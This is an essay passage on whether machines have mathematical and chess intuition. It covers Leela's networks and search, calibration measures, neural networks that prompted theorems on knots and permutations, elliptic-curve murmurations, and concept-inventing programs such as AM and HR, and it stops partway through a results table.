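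Puzzles are also an incomplete test of chess judgement. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Most positions in a game lack the striking solution that every puzzle has, so a player who always expects one will often choose a bad move.

### What search adds

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how much search helped a much smaller network, with 6.3 million parameters. He trained it by self-play for two and a half days and tested it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

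| Searches per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

With a hundred searches, the network had an expected score of about 99% against the same network without search. Each further tenfold increase in search added less. These ratings are on a different scale from Monroe and colleagues' ratings, so the two networks' strengths cannot be compared directly.

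As in AlphaZero, the search relies on the network's quick judgement to decide where to look. At each position in its tree, Braun's program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. After 100 visits, a move with P = 0.5 that the search has tried 40 times gets a bonus of 0.18, while an untried move with P = 0.01 gets 0.15. The search therefore spends most of its early effort on moves with high P, but turns to moves with low P if the results are poor. P does roughly what Poincaré wanted from intuition, since the search uses it to choose which of many possible routes to explore.

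The strongest programs still depend on this combination. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both using search.

### Right moves that the network overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how an earlier Leela network chooses a move. To get the move chosen after each layer, they skipped the later layers and passed that layer's activations directly to the output stage. Playing the moves chosen after layer 10 gave a rating of 1,082, compared with 2,268 for the complete network.

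In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that passed the same filters. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

Erik Jenner and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the network represents future moves. To test whether it uses them, they took a slightly altered position and copied its activations into the original, one square at a time. Changing the activations for the square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large effect on the first move. Sandmann and colleagues found the same effect in the forgotten puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. When they shifted the activations away from safe play and towards aggression,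 the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety overrides many of the solutions. It doesn't show that the preference is bad for the network's chess, because the researchers had selected positions in which the network failed.

These experiments suggest that a single pass may involve some reasoning, since the network works out some consequences of a move, although it cannot report them. Its error also resembles a seeming in the functional sense. Sandmann and colleagues had the network evaluate the positions that followed the right move and its own choice, and it rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But those evaluations took further passes, so the network did not have them when it chose.

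Miłosz and colleagues found that the right move was the newer network's second choice in 71% of the failures they examined. Further training by self-play mostly turned such near misses into first choices, and recovered no solution to which the network had originally given a probability of less than about 5%.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts behind such choices in the same network. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to split its computation into features, then removed features and recorded how the move probabilities changed. In one position, the network gave a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate. They traced the mistake to features that exaggerated the defensive importance of one pawn. Such failures are rare, since the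 network solves 99.9% of mates in one, and a single case is little evidence of how it usually decides.

Some features are also better identified than others. One that Lin and colleagues interpret as an enemy knight matched its rule perfectly. Another, which they interpret as a square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, matched its rule only 64.5% of the times it was active. That rule tested only for squares where the piece gives check, a much weaker condition than checkmate.

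### Quick wrong answers in language models

In one problem psychologists use to study misleading intuitions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave problems of this type to a series of OpenAI's language models. The larger models before ChatGPT tended to give the tempting answer, as people do. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, and remained accurate when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning, so the improvement did not depend only on slow, step-by-step work. Many of their successors produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a correct final answer from such a model is not evidence of good intuition.

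Familiar problems are a poor test because a model may have memorised the answers. A better test would include versions in which the tempting answer is right. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that has only memorised the answer to the original problem will output 5 cents. Researchers could then compare immediate answers with answers after reasoning.

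Geometry offers less familiar traps. D'Alessandro and Stevens describe Alexandria, a trainee teacher who had to say how the surface of a spherical cap grows as the cap gets taller. She imagined cutting it into strips of equal height and concluded that the strips get larger and larger. In fact they are all equal. For a sphere of radius R, a thin strip of height Δh has a circumference of 2πr, where r is its distance from the axis, and a slanted width of (R/r)Δh. Its area is

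2πr × (R/r)Δh = 2πRΔh

The strips nearer the top are shorter but more slanted, and the two effects cancel. Alexandria judged quickly, and similar reasoning had worked for a cone, but she had no experience of shapes where the slant changes. She later based her judgements on the structure of the formulas and did better. D'Alessandro and Stevens conclude that mature intuition must be reliable and insightful as well as fast and fluent.

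Practice matters for machines too. Chess is as regular for a language model as for Leela, and both are usually transformers, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that language models struggle with the game. They train mostly on text, which gives them little practice choosing moves and finding out whether those moves were good.

### Knowing when a judgement may be wrong

A system's confidence is calibrated if it is right about as often as its probabilities imply. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

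calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A system that gives every answer a 70% probability of being right, and is right 70% of the time, has no calibration error, but its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first system scores 0.21. A system that gives 90% to half of its answers and 50% to the rest, and is right that often in each half, scores 0.17.

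OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers were close to its accuracy before it was trained to be an assistant, and less close afterward. Training can therefore weaken a model's calibration, but this result doesn't measure the calibration of current models.

Incentives can explain part of the problem. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", guessing always pays. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

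p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Chess networks estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Miłosz and colleagues measure uncertainty about the result by the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0 when the result is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The entropy was 0.89 in a balanced opening and 0.008 in an endgame where one of 24 legal moves gave checkmate. In that endgame, however, the network assigned a probability of only 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to a check that was not mate. A good estimate of who is winning therefore does not establish that a network can detect when its choice of move is doubtful.

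To save time, Braun's system resigns games that appear lost, but it plays some of them to the end to measure how often resigning would have been a mistake. The same approach could test other quick judgements that a system normally acts on without checking.

### Judging which mathematics is promising

Turing pointed out that a machine could in principle find any proof by listing all the valid ones, which takes patience rather than ingenuity. In practice the list is far too long. With 30 possible steps at each stage, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten steps. If good judgement reduced the choice to three steps at each stage, there would be 59,049.

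Language models may already help mathematicians find promising proof strategies. Avigad writes that systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini often give proofs that are not quite correct but still useful, because they are better at suggesting strategies than at getting every detail right. He describes programs in which a language model sketches a proof and conventional software fills in the gaps. This is an expert's assessment rather than a controlled comparison, and Avigad says the field is changing too fast to predict a few months ahead. A finished proof is also weak evidence that a system can tell which approaches are promising, because it may have tried many bad ones first.

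A fair test would measure a model's judgement separately from its ability to prove results. Researchers could choose conjectures that were unresolved when the model's training data ended, ask it for an immediate probability that each is true, and compute the Brier score once mathematicians have settled them. They would need to compare that score with the one obtained by giving every conjecture the same probability, equal to the share that turned out true, since conjectures that experts publish may be true more often than not. To test the model's judgement of approaches, they could ask it to rank several proof strategies, then check the ranking by spending the same effort on each.

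Judgements of importance are harder to test. Bernhard Riemann's definition of the complex zeta function in 1859 opened the way to the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. If an idea's value takes 37 years to become clear, neither a mathematician nor a machine can get much practice with prompt feedback. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, quick judgements of importance therefore deserve less trust than quick judgements about chess moves. A model could learn to predict which papers mathematicians will cite, but it might be learning their tastes and habits rather than which ideas are fruitful.

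### Conditions for machine intuition

One can combine the measurable parts of the four accounts into a short list. It is a synthesis that none of the philosophers or researchers proposed. A machine's judgement would count as intuitive in this sense if it met four conditions:

1. It is fast. The system answers without an external search or a written derivation.
2. It is right on new cases, including cases designed to make familiar shortcuts fail.
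3. It rests on a learned concept. Changing the system's representation of the concept changes the judgement as predicted, across several tasks.
4. It comes with some awareness of its limits. The system is less confident where it is more often wrong.

The second condition rules out memorised answers, and the third rules out a lucky collection of unrelated rules. Leela's network clearly meets the first condition, and it meets the second for most short tactics but less well for long ones. The evidence for the third is promising because researchers have changed the network's choices by altering features and directions, but incomplete because their meaning is only partly established. On the fourth, the network's estimate of the result contains useful information, but the endgame example shows that this is not the same as identifying which moves to doubt.

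Chudnoff would object that the list leaves out the experience that makes something an intuition. He is right, and measuring speed or accuracy would not answer his objection. The list describes what intuition does, which is enough to decide when to rely on a machine's judgement, but not to decide whether the machine has experiences.

A different objection is that a system could meet all four conditions without understanding anything. An essay in Boston Review cites Aristotle's *nous*, an immediate grasp of something that supposedly cannot be put into words, and notes that philosophers still disagree about what mathematical understanding is. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as solving variations of a problem, recognising where a theorem applies and finding similar proofs. He thinks a theory of understanding can ignore whether it is a brain or a network that has them.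 On his view, a system with good intuition already has some understanding, though how much is still an open question.

D'Alessandro and Stevens reach a similar view by imagining an AI called Alpha, which has no stored mathematical beliefs but has strong, mostly correct feelings about the answers to mathematical questions. They compare it with Omega, which knows every mathematical fact but finds none of them compelling. They judge that Alpha has some understanding and that Omega's is incomplete. Their judgement about Alpha is plausible if its answers extend to new problems and are consistent with each other, but one could reasonably require more, such as the ability to say why an answer is right or what would make it wrong.

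Leela's network falls short here in a measurable way. If stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw, a good player would immediately reconsider many endgames. The network has no input for the rules, so its first choices would stay the same until someone retrained it.

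## Patterns that networks found in mathematics and people then named

A network can correctly predict a mathematical quantity without anyone knowing why. Mathematicians have sometimes investigated such a network by checking which inputs its predictions depended on, looking for a formula that would explain the dependence, and then trying to prove a theorem about it. The resulting concepts have definitions, so they are easier to judge than the ones taken from AlphaZero, but it is harder to tell how much of each concept was already in the trained model.

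### Two descriptions of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed curve in three-dimensional space, like a tangled rope with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when you move the curve without cutting it. *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures* (Lackenby, 2023) divides knot theory into three distinct subfields. Lackenby and András Juhász, both at Oxford, worked with DeepMind to look for links between invariants from two of these subfields.

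One of these invariants is the signature, a whole number. To compute it, one takes a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, chooses a basic set of loops on it, and counts how often each loop winds around copies of the loops pushed slightly off the surface. The counts give a symmetric matrix, and the signature is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of its negative ones. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some vector.) For the trefoil, the simplest knot, one such matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The signature also limits how simple a surface the knot can bound in four dimensions.

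The other description concerns the space around the knot. For most knots this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Each knot has at most one such geometry, so any measurement of it, such as its volume, is an invariant. The tube-shaped region close to the knot is called the cusp. Its surface is a parallelogram with opposite sides glued together. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian, goes once around it. If one draws the parallelogram in the complex plane with the longitude along the real axis, a positive number λ describes the longitude and a complex number μ the meridian.

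Nobody had known of a connection between these measurements and the signature.

### From a prediction to a theorem

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not been trained on, against a baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error because knot signatures are always even.

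To find out which inputs mattered, they measured how sharply the loss L responds to a small change in each input xᵢ:

importance of input i = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The three inputs that stood out were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network trained on those three alone did as well as the original. The mathematicians now knew which inputs mattered but not how they combined, because the measure only ranks inputs.

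The mathematicians plotted the signature against the real part of μ and coloured the points by λ. Lackenby recalls that they first noticed a strong correlation between the signs of the signature and of Re(μ). They then found a single quantity that explained the plot, which they named the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A path that leaves the meridian at a right angle runs along the knot until it returns to the meridian. The path covers one longitude minus some number of meridians, and the slope is that number, which need not be whole.

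Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a twelve-crossing knot with λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i. Its slope is

27.7228 × (−1.2838) / 1.9129 ≈ −18.6

and its signature σ is −8, so the slope is fairly close to 2σ = −16. The mathematicians conjectured that the gap between the two is never much larger than the volume of the surrounding space:

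|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for every knot. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. To disprove it, the researchers built knots from repeated braids, and twisting shows why such examples exist. Take three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction and give them q full twists. Up to a bounded error, the slope changes by −9q and 2σ changes by −8q. The gap therefore grows like q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

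The corrected version, which they proved, says that there is a constant c such that for every hyperbolic knot

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space outside the cusp contains a very short closed loop. Heavy twisting creates such loops, so the right-hand side grows and allows the larger gap. The constant must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think 0.3 may be enough. In a second theorem they removed r by adding a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

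The mathematicians proved the result without a network. They constructed a surface bounded by the knot, with its complexity limited by the volume and r, and applied an older theorem that computes the signature from any such surface.

The natural slope has also helped with other questions. In an operation called surgery, one removes a tube around a knot and glues it back differently. The result is usually hyperbolic, and the theorem limits where the exceptions can be. One well-known knot has exceptions at 16, 17, 18, 18.5, 19 and 20, close to both −2σ = 16 and −slope ≈ 18.2. Davies and colleagues believe nobody had noticed this connection with the signature before. Mathematicians can thus use the slope to sort cases, draw inferences and work on new problems, so at least in their hands it meets the report's middle standard for a concept.

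### Whether the slope was in the network

A linear model with the slope as its only input also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope carries about as much usable information as the network extracted from all its inputs. The network may compute something close to the slope, but another function of λ and μ could give the same answers on ordinary knots. Probing the hidden layers for the slope, then intervening on what the probe finds, would test this directly. The published analysis measured only how important each input was, so it is safer to say that the network found a dependence from which people worked out the concept.

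Lackenby makes a stronger claim. Under the heading "The machine knew all along!", he points out that the fourth and fifth most important inputs later appeared as corrections in the two theorems. The ranking was a useful hint, but "knew" seems too strong. The network with only three inputs was equally accurate, so the other two must have added little on typical knots. Lackenby also lists a tendency to ignore outliers among the weaknesses of machine learning, and the knots that refuted the conjecture were outliers that people had to build.

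The slope was new to people in a limited sense. Other mathematicians had defined similar quantities, though apparently without connecting hyperbolic geometry to the signature. It also adds no expressive power, since anyone who can divide complex numbers can define it. Like the "fork" in chess, it is valuable because it picks out one useful combination from a great many possible ones.

### Ernest Davis's criticism

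Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks DeepMind exaggerated the role of deep learning (TechTalks, *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?*, 2021). He argues that deep learning is strongest when each case has a very large number of low-level inputs, such as pixels, and no small group of them determines the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, and the signature depended on three of them in a simple way. Davis saw no good reason to use a network with 200,000 parameters when conventional statistics would have been more suitable. He also pointed out that human experts have to decide how to generate and encode the data.

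Davis particularly objected to the claim that the network had guided intuition. In his view, a mathematical idea is intuitive if it makes sense in terms of something familiar, like space or motion, and correlations over a million examples don't give anyone that kind of understanding. The mathematicians received "some advice as to which features of the problem seemed to be important". He considered this useful, but just another tool for experimental mathematics.

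Geordie Williamson, a mathematician who worked on the same DeepMind project, described it very differently, writing in The Conversation that in his part of the project "the model was providing intuition". The University of Oxford argues that progress in the knot work would have been difficult without machine learning because there are so many knot invariants. Davies and colleagues accept that older methods can recover simple relations, such as Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of faces equals the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus 2. They recommend networks for relations that are nonlinear or involve many dimensions.

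These defend the project but do not answer Davis directly. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, does not mention him and even supports part of his case. Williamson advises mathematicians to use deep learning when a problem is difficult because it has many dimensions, whereas the knot problem was nonlinear but had few dimensions.

Davis is probably right that a simpler method could have found the clue. Since the signs of Re(μ) and the signature usually agree, an ordinary correlation would have drawn attention to Re(μ). But finding the connection still required someone to compare invariants from two separate subfields. Davies and colleagues also mention that KnotInfo, a standard table of knots, lists Re(μ) without its sign, so a search of that table would have missed the agreement in sign, the most visible part of the pattern.

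Williamson gives an example of how much the encoding matters. A permutation is a reordering of the numbers 1 to n. Its right descents are the positions where the next number is smaller, and its left descents are the numbers i that come later in the list than i + 1. The two are mathematically symmetric, because the left descents of a permutation are the right descents of its inverse. A network that received permutations of 35 numbers as lists learned the right descents within seconds, but hardly ever got the left descents right even after long training. When the researchers encoded each permutation as a matrix, the difference disappeared. A network may therefore miss a pattern because the encoding is poor, and when it finds one, much of the credit may belong to the person who chose the encoding.

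### Hypercubes in graphs of permutations

The network had more to do in Williamson's own problem, which concerns certain pairs of permutations. Each pair has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which helps describe the basic building blocks of symmetry. It also has a Bruhat graph, which links the permutations lying between the two whenever they differ by a swap of two elements. Mathematicians conjectured in the 1980s that the unlabelled graph is enough to determine the polynomial. The graphs can have hundreds of thousands of points, which makes patterns hard for a person to see.

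A network trained on about 20,000 graphs predicted the coefficients of the polynomials with roughly 98% accuracy, which suggested that some rule existed. The researchers then used gradients to find the parts of each graph that most affected the network's predictions. Swaps involving the first or last position appeared in these parts more often than expected. The researchers had not given the network the labels that identify these swaps, and nobody can recover the labels from the unlabelled graph.

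This observation led the mathematicians to split each graph into two parts, a hypercube (a square or cube generalised to any number of dimensions) and a graph belonging to a smaller set of permutations. They proved a formula that computes the polynomial from one such split. They also conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for any such split, and checked this on about 3 million graphs for permutations of up to seven objects and more than 130,000 larger graphs. A proof of this conjecture would settle the original one for permutations.

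The case for structure inside the network is stronger here than with the knots, because the network was sensitive to a distinction that was not among its inputs, whereas the three important knot measurements were inputs. But no intervention tested whether the network represented a hypercube. People also supplied part of the idea. The researchers gave the network a subgraph suggested by earlier mathematics, and it became much more accurate. Davis puts its error rate on the preprocessed data at about one fortieth of the original.

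The time each stage took also gives a rough idea of the division of labour. Williamson's lecture slides *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (2026) list about two weeks for training the network, two months for inspecting its gradients and seven months for reaching the formula.

### Murmurations

In the case of elliptic curves, the model was much simpler than a neural network. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

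y² = x³ + Ax + B

with whole numbers A and B, apart from a few exceptional choices. Its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions generate its infinite supply of solutions, and is 0 if the supply is finite. Ranks are hard to compute. It is much easier to choose a prime p and count the solutions modulo p, including one extra "point at infinity". If the count is Nₚ, number theorists record

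aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ

For y² = x³ − x + 1 and p = 5, the values x = 0, 1 and 4 give two solutions each, x = 3 gives one and x = 2 gives none. With the extra point, N₅ is 8 and a₅ is 6 − 8 = −2. Repeating this for many primes represents the curve as a list of numbers that a statistical model can use.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had found that linear regression could learn to predict the rank from such lists. Number theorists had reason to expect some connection, since Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had related ranks to these counts in the 1960s. While trying to understand why the prediction worked, the three researchers and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged the lists. They took all the curves of rank r whose conductors lay in a certain range, and computed for each prime

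fᵣ(p) = average of aₚ over those curves

*Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022) reports a pattern in a_p, a number calculated by counting an elliptic curve's points modulo a prime p. The paper averages a_p over curves that have the same rank and whose conductors fall in a given range. The conductor is a whole number that records the primes modulo which a curve becomes singular. The average rises and falls in waves as p increases, and the paper's title compares this pattern to a flock of starlings.

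Williamson calls this a new phenomenon that people could have noticed decades ago. He also says that sorting by conductor is critical. Sorting probably matters because the positions of the waves depend on the conductor, so averaging over very different conductors would blur them. A public database of elliptic curves made it easy to sort and average large numbers of them.

A linear model has no hidden layers in which to form a concept, but its weights could still contain a trace of the waves. Suppose that one wants to separate curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. If the values of aₚ for different primes vary independently, and equally widely in both groups, the linear rule that separates the groups best gives each prime a weight proportional to

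(f₁(p) − f₀(p)) / (variance of aₚ)

A wave in the difference between the averages would then appear as a wave in the weights. But the model would use each weight separately, and its predictions would be the same if someone shuffled the primes the same way in every list. The wave exists only when the primes are arranged by size. The regression therefore prompted the discovery and may have contained the numbers behind it, but people put those numbers in the order that forms the wave.

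Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, credits the mathematician Andrew Sutherland with extensive computations that clarified murmurations and revealed signs of them in other families of objects. Nina Zubrilina then proved, in *Murmurations* (2023), that they exist for a large class of modular forms. These are highly symmetric functions, and every elliptic curve has one whose coefficients at the primes are the numbers aₚ. But most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves, so a theorem about averages over all of them does not by itself explain the waves that He and colleagues observed.

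Other researchers have since found murmurations in several more families. *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) cites work on modular forms grouped by weight, a number that describes their symmetry. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) and *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) study elliptic curves again, but order them by height, which depends on the size of A and B. Mathematicians can now ask whether a new family has murmurations, which is a good sign that the word names a reusable concept.

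### Patterns that are harder or easier to read

A good prediction does not always lead to a concept. Lackenby describes work by Vishnu Jejjala, Arjun Kar and Onkar Parrikar, whose results with a neural network suggested that a knot's Jones polynomial, an invariant from the third subfield, contains information about its hyperbolic volume. In 2023 he still thought this was hard to state as a conjecture. Such a network could predict accurately because it has found a regularity for which people lack a good concept, or because it combines many weak regularities that have no short description.

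The method also depends on the network learning the function. Williamson reports that networks usually do badly when a tiny change in the input can reverse the answer. One example is deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, since changing any entry changes the answer. A network trained on a tenth of the lists of length ten did not reliably learn the rule. He and his colleagues also had little success with the Möbius function, which depends on the prime factors of a number. Many simple functions in pure mathematics are this sensitive to small changes, so networks may be worst at some of the patterns that mathematicians care about most.

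In the newest example in Williamson's 2026 lecture, he and his colleagues looked for the largest hypercube in the Bruhat graph of all permutations of n objects. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise Python programs. Overnight it produced a program that worked for every n. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, noticed that the result had a simple description when n is a power of 2. The team named the permutations involved "dyadically well-distributed" and proved that they give hypercubes whose dimension grows at least in proportion to n log n. People still had to recognise the idea and prove the theorem, but they could start from a short program instead of having to interpret activations or a table of gradients. Williamson says he knows of no other case in which AlphaEvolve found a solution for general n.

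## Programs built to invent mathematical concepts

AlphaEvolve's hypercubes became a concept only when people read the program and named what they saw. Since the 1970s, some researchers have instead built programs that output definitions. These programs can produce endless definitions, but nearly all are worthless, so their designers have to state precisely what makes a concept worth having.

### From divisors to primes

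Douglas Lenat wrote the best known of these programs, AM, for his doctorate at Stanford (Lenat, 1976). AM started with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and 115 simple concepts, such as set union and equality, but no concept of number. It could not prove anything. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, most of them blank, for information such as its definition, examples and estimated worth. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. A task could fill a slot, create a concept or add further tasks.

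Three of the heuristics were especially important for reaching prime numbers:

1. If very few things satisfy a condition, try a weaker condition.
2. If an operation is interesting, study its inverse.
3. If a function's values can be put in order, study the inputs that give extreme values.

Few of AM's examples were equal to each other, so the first rule weakened equality to "has the same length as", a forerunner of the concept of number. AM had the concept of multiplication by its 57th task, and the second rule derived divisors from it. At task 66, the third rule led AM to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, such as 13, and 11 numbers with three, such as 49. The numbers with three divisors were all squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM estimated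 the probability that this was a coincidence at below 0.001 and raised its interest score for "Numbers-with-2-divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then named them "Primes".

AM conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It rated the first as probably very useful and the second as "cute but useless". One of its rules favoured conjectures that connected a concept with the operation it came from, and primes came from division. The ratings were sensible, since number theory depends on unique factorisation, while Goldbach's conjecture is famous mainly because nobody has proved it.

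Lenat counted about 200 new concepts, of which he thought about 130 were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. The failures included the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2, and the operation of composing composition with itself. He was surprised by the concept of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, and worked out a small theory of them before learning that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

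### Lisp and the person reading the output

Lenat later acknowledged that much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, a programming language designed for handling lists. The step from equality to length is an example. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then applying the same test to the rest, until both lists run out together. Deleting the check on the first items leaves a program that tests whether the lists have the same length. This crude edit produces a meaningful concept because Lisp already describes lists well. In a less suitable language, most edits of this size would produce nonsense.

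*EURISKO* describes Lenat's successor to AM, which extended it to several other subjects. According to Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), that work showed that the form of a discovery program's definitions must closely match their meaning.

Haase also examined how AM got from length to number. The program replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that all lists of three items became (T T T). This gave it one standard list for each length, and Lenat named these lists "Numbers". In Haase's view, AM had only a special kind of list, and Lenat supplied the connection with number when he chose the name. Haase admits that this might not matter if AM then used the lists as numbers, and it did use them to define multiplication. The objection is weaker still for primes, because the new name changed only a label and AM used the concept in several later conjectures.

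His other, more damaging complaint is that the rule that produced numbers could not be applied to its own results, so AM used it only once. A better version of the rule might have grouped whole numbers by their remainders, as AM's rule had grouped lists by their length, and so reached modular arithmetic. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown give a related explanation, that AM stalled because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new subjects it reached.

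Nobody established how much of AM's success came from the heuristics and how much from Lisp. Lenat ran one helpful test, adding points, lines, angles and triangles but no new heuristics. AM reached congruent and similar triangles, so its heuristics were not tailored to numbers alone. But it still wrote its definitions in Lisp, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also called *AM*, complained that Lenat's techniques were obscure despite the program's impressive performance. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to explain its results.

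### Refactorable numbers

Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, relied on a small set of production rules that turn old concepts into new ones. In its first trial in number theory it produced the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their own count of divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6. Rules like HR's can reach this definition from multiplication in three steps:

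1. Start from "x × z = y" and add "there is a z such that". This gives "x divides y".
2. Count the numbers x that divide y. This gives the number of divisors, written τ(y).
3. Put the second definition into the first. This gives "τ(y) divides y".

Colton found that the sequence was missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a standard reference. He then proved several theorems about it, including that every odd refactorable number is a square. If an odd number n is divisible by its count of divisors, that count must be odd too. Divisors come in pairs, d and n/d, so the count is odd only when some d equals n/d, which makes n a square.

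HR also made conjectures, some of them false. One implied that no square refactorable number is divisible by one less than its number of divisors. HR had data only for numbers up to 100, but the smallest counterexample is 36,360,900.

In February 1999 Colton published the refactorable numbers as a machine invention. The next month he learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined them in a 1990 paper as "tau numbers", and had proved that their share of the whole numbers tends to zero. HR had still produced a concept that mathematicians independently thought worth studying, which is some evidence of good selection. But Colton had done much of the selecting, since he noticed the sequence and developed its theory. The case also shows that a concept's absence from a database is weak evidence that it is new. Lenat had also mistaken Ramanujan's numbers for a new concept.

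### When a definition pays for itself

One precise answer to what makes a concept worth having is that it saves space. A definition earns its place if the cost of stating it, plus the cost of all its later uses, is less than the cost of doing without it. Suppose that a phrase of 12 symbols occurs ten times in a text. Writing it out each time costs 120 symbols. Stating it once costs 12, a one-symbol name costs 1 and ten uses of the name cost 10, for a total of 23. In general, naming a phrase of L symbols that occurs n times saves

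nL − (L + 1 + n)

symbols, which is positive only if (n − 1)(L − 1) is greater than 2. The 12-symbol phrase is worth naming by its second use, while a phrase of two symbols has to occur four times. A name of this kind adds no expressive power in Fodor's sense, but it helps a learner with limited memory, as in Rule and Piantadosi's argument about chunking.

DreamCoder, a program by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, applies roughly this rule to computer programs. It solves a set of small programming problems, looks for pieces that the solutions share, and adds a piece to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions. This process, called library learning, lets later solutions use the new piece as a single step, so a search may find programs that were previously too long to find.

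The rule favours definitions that shorten statements, but that is not enough to identify new concepts. A symbol for "for every whole number n", a common phrase in number theory, would save a good deal of space, but nobody would call that symbol a discovery. A stronger version of the rule also counts the length of proofs, which favours definitions that make hard results easy to prove over those that only abbreviate common phrases.

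A library does not necessarily improve a system's results either. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested one in FERMAT, a modern system similar to HR. FERMAT's rules produce definitions and conjectures, conventional software tries to prove the conjectures, and a scoring program selects which concepts to develop next. People wrote HR's scoring rules by hand, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write scoring programs, kept the successful ones and asked for improved versions. In one variant, a language model also extracted useful pieces of successful programs every eight rounds and stored them in a library.

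They gave each program one point for every item it reached from a list of known concepts and results. The list had 180 items for number theory and 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. These are the average scores for runs of 60 seconds:

| How the system scored concepts | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
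| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
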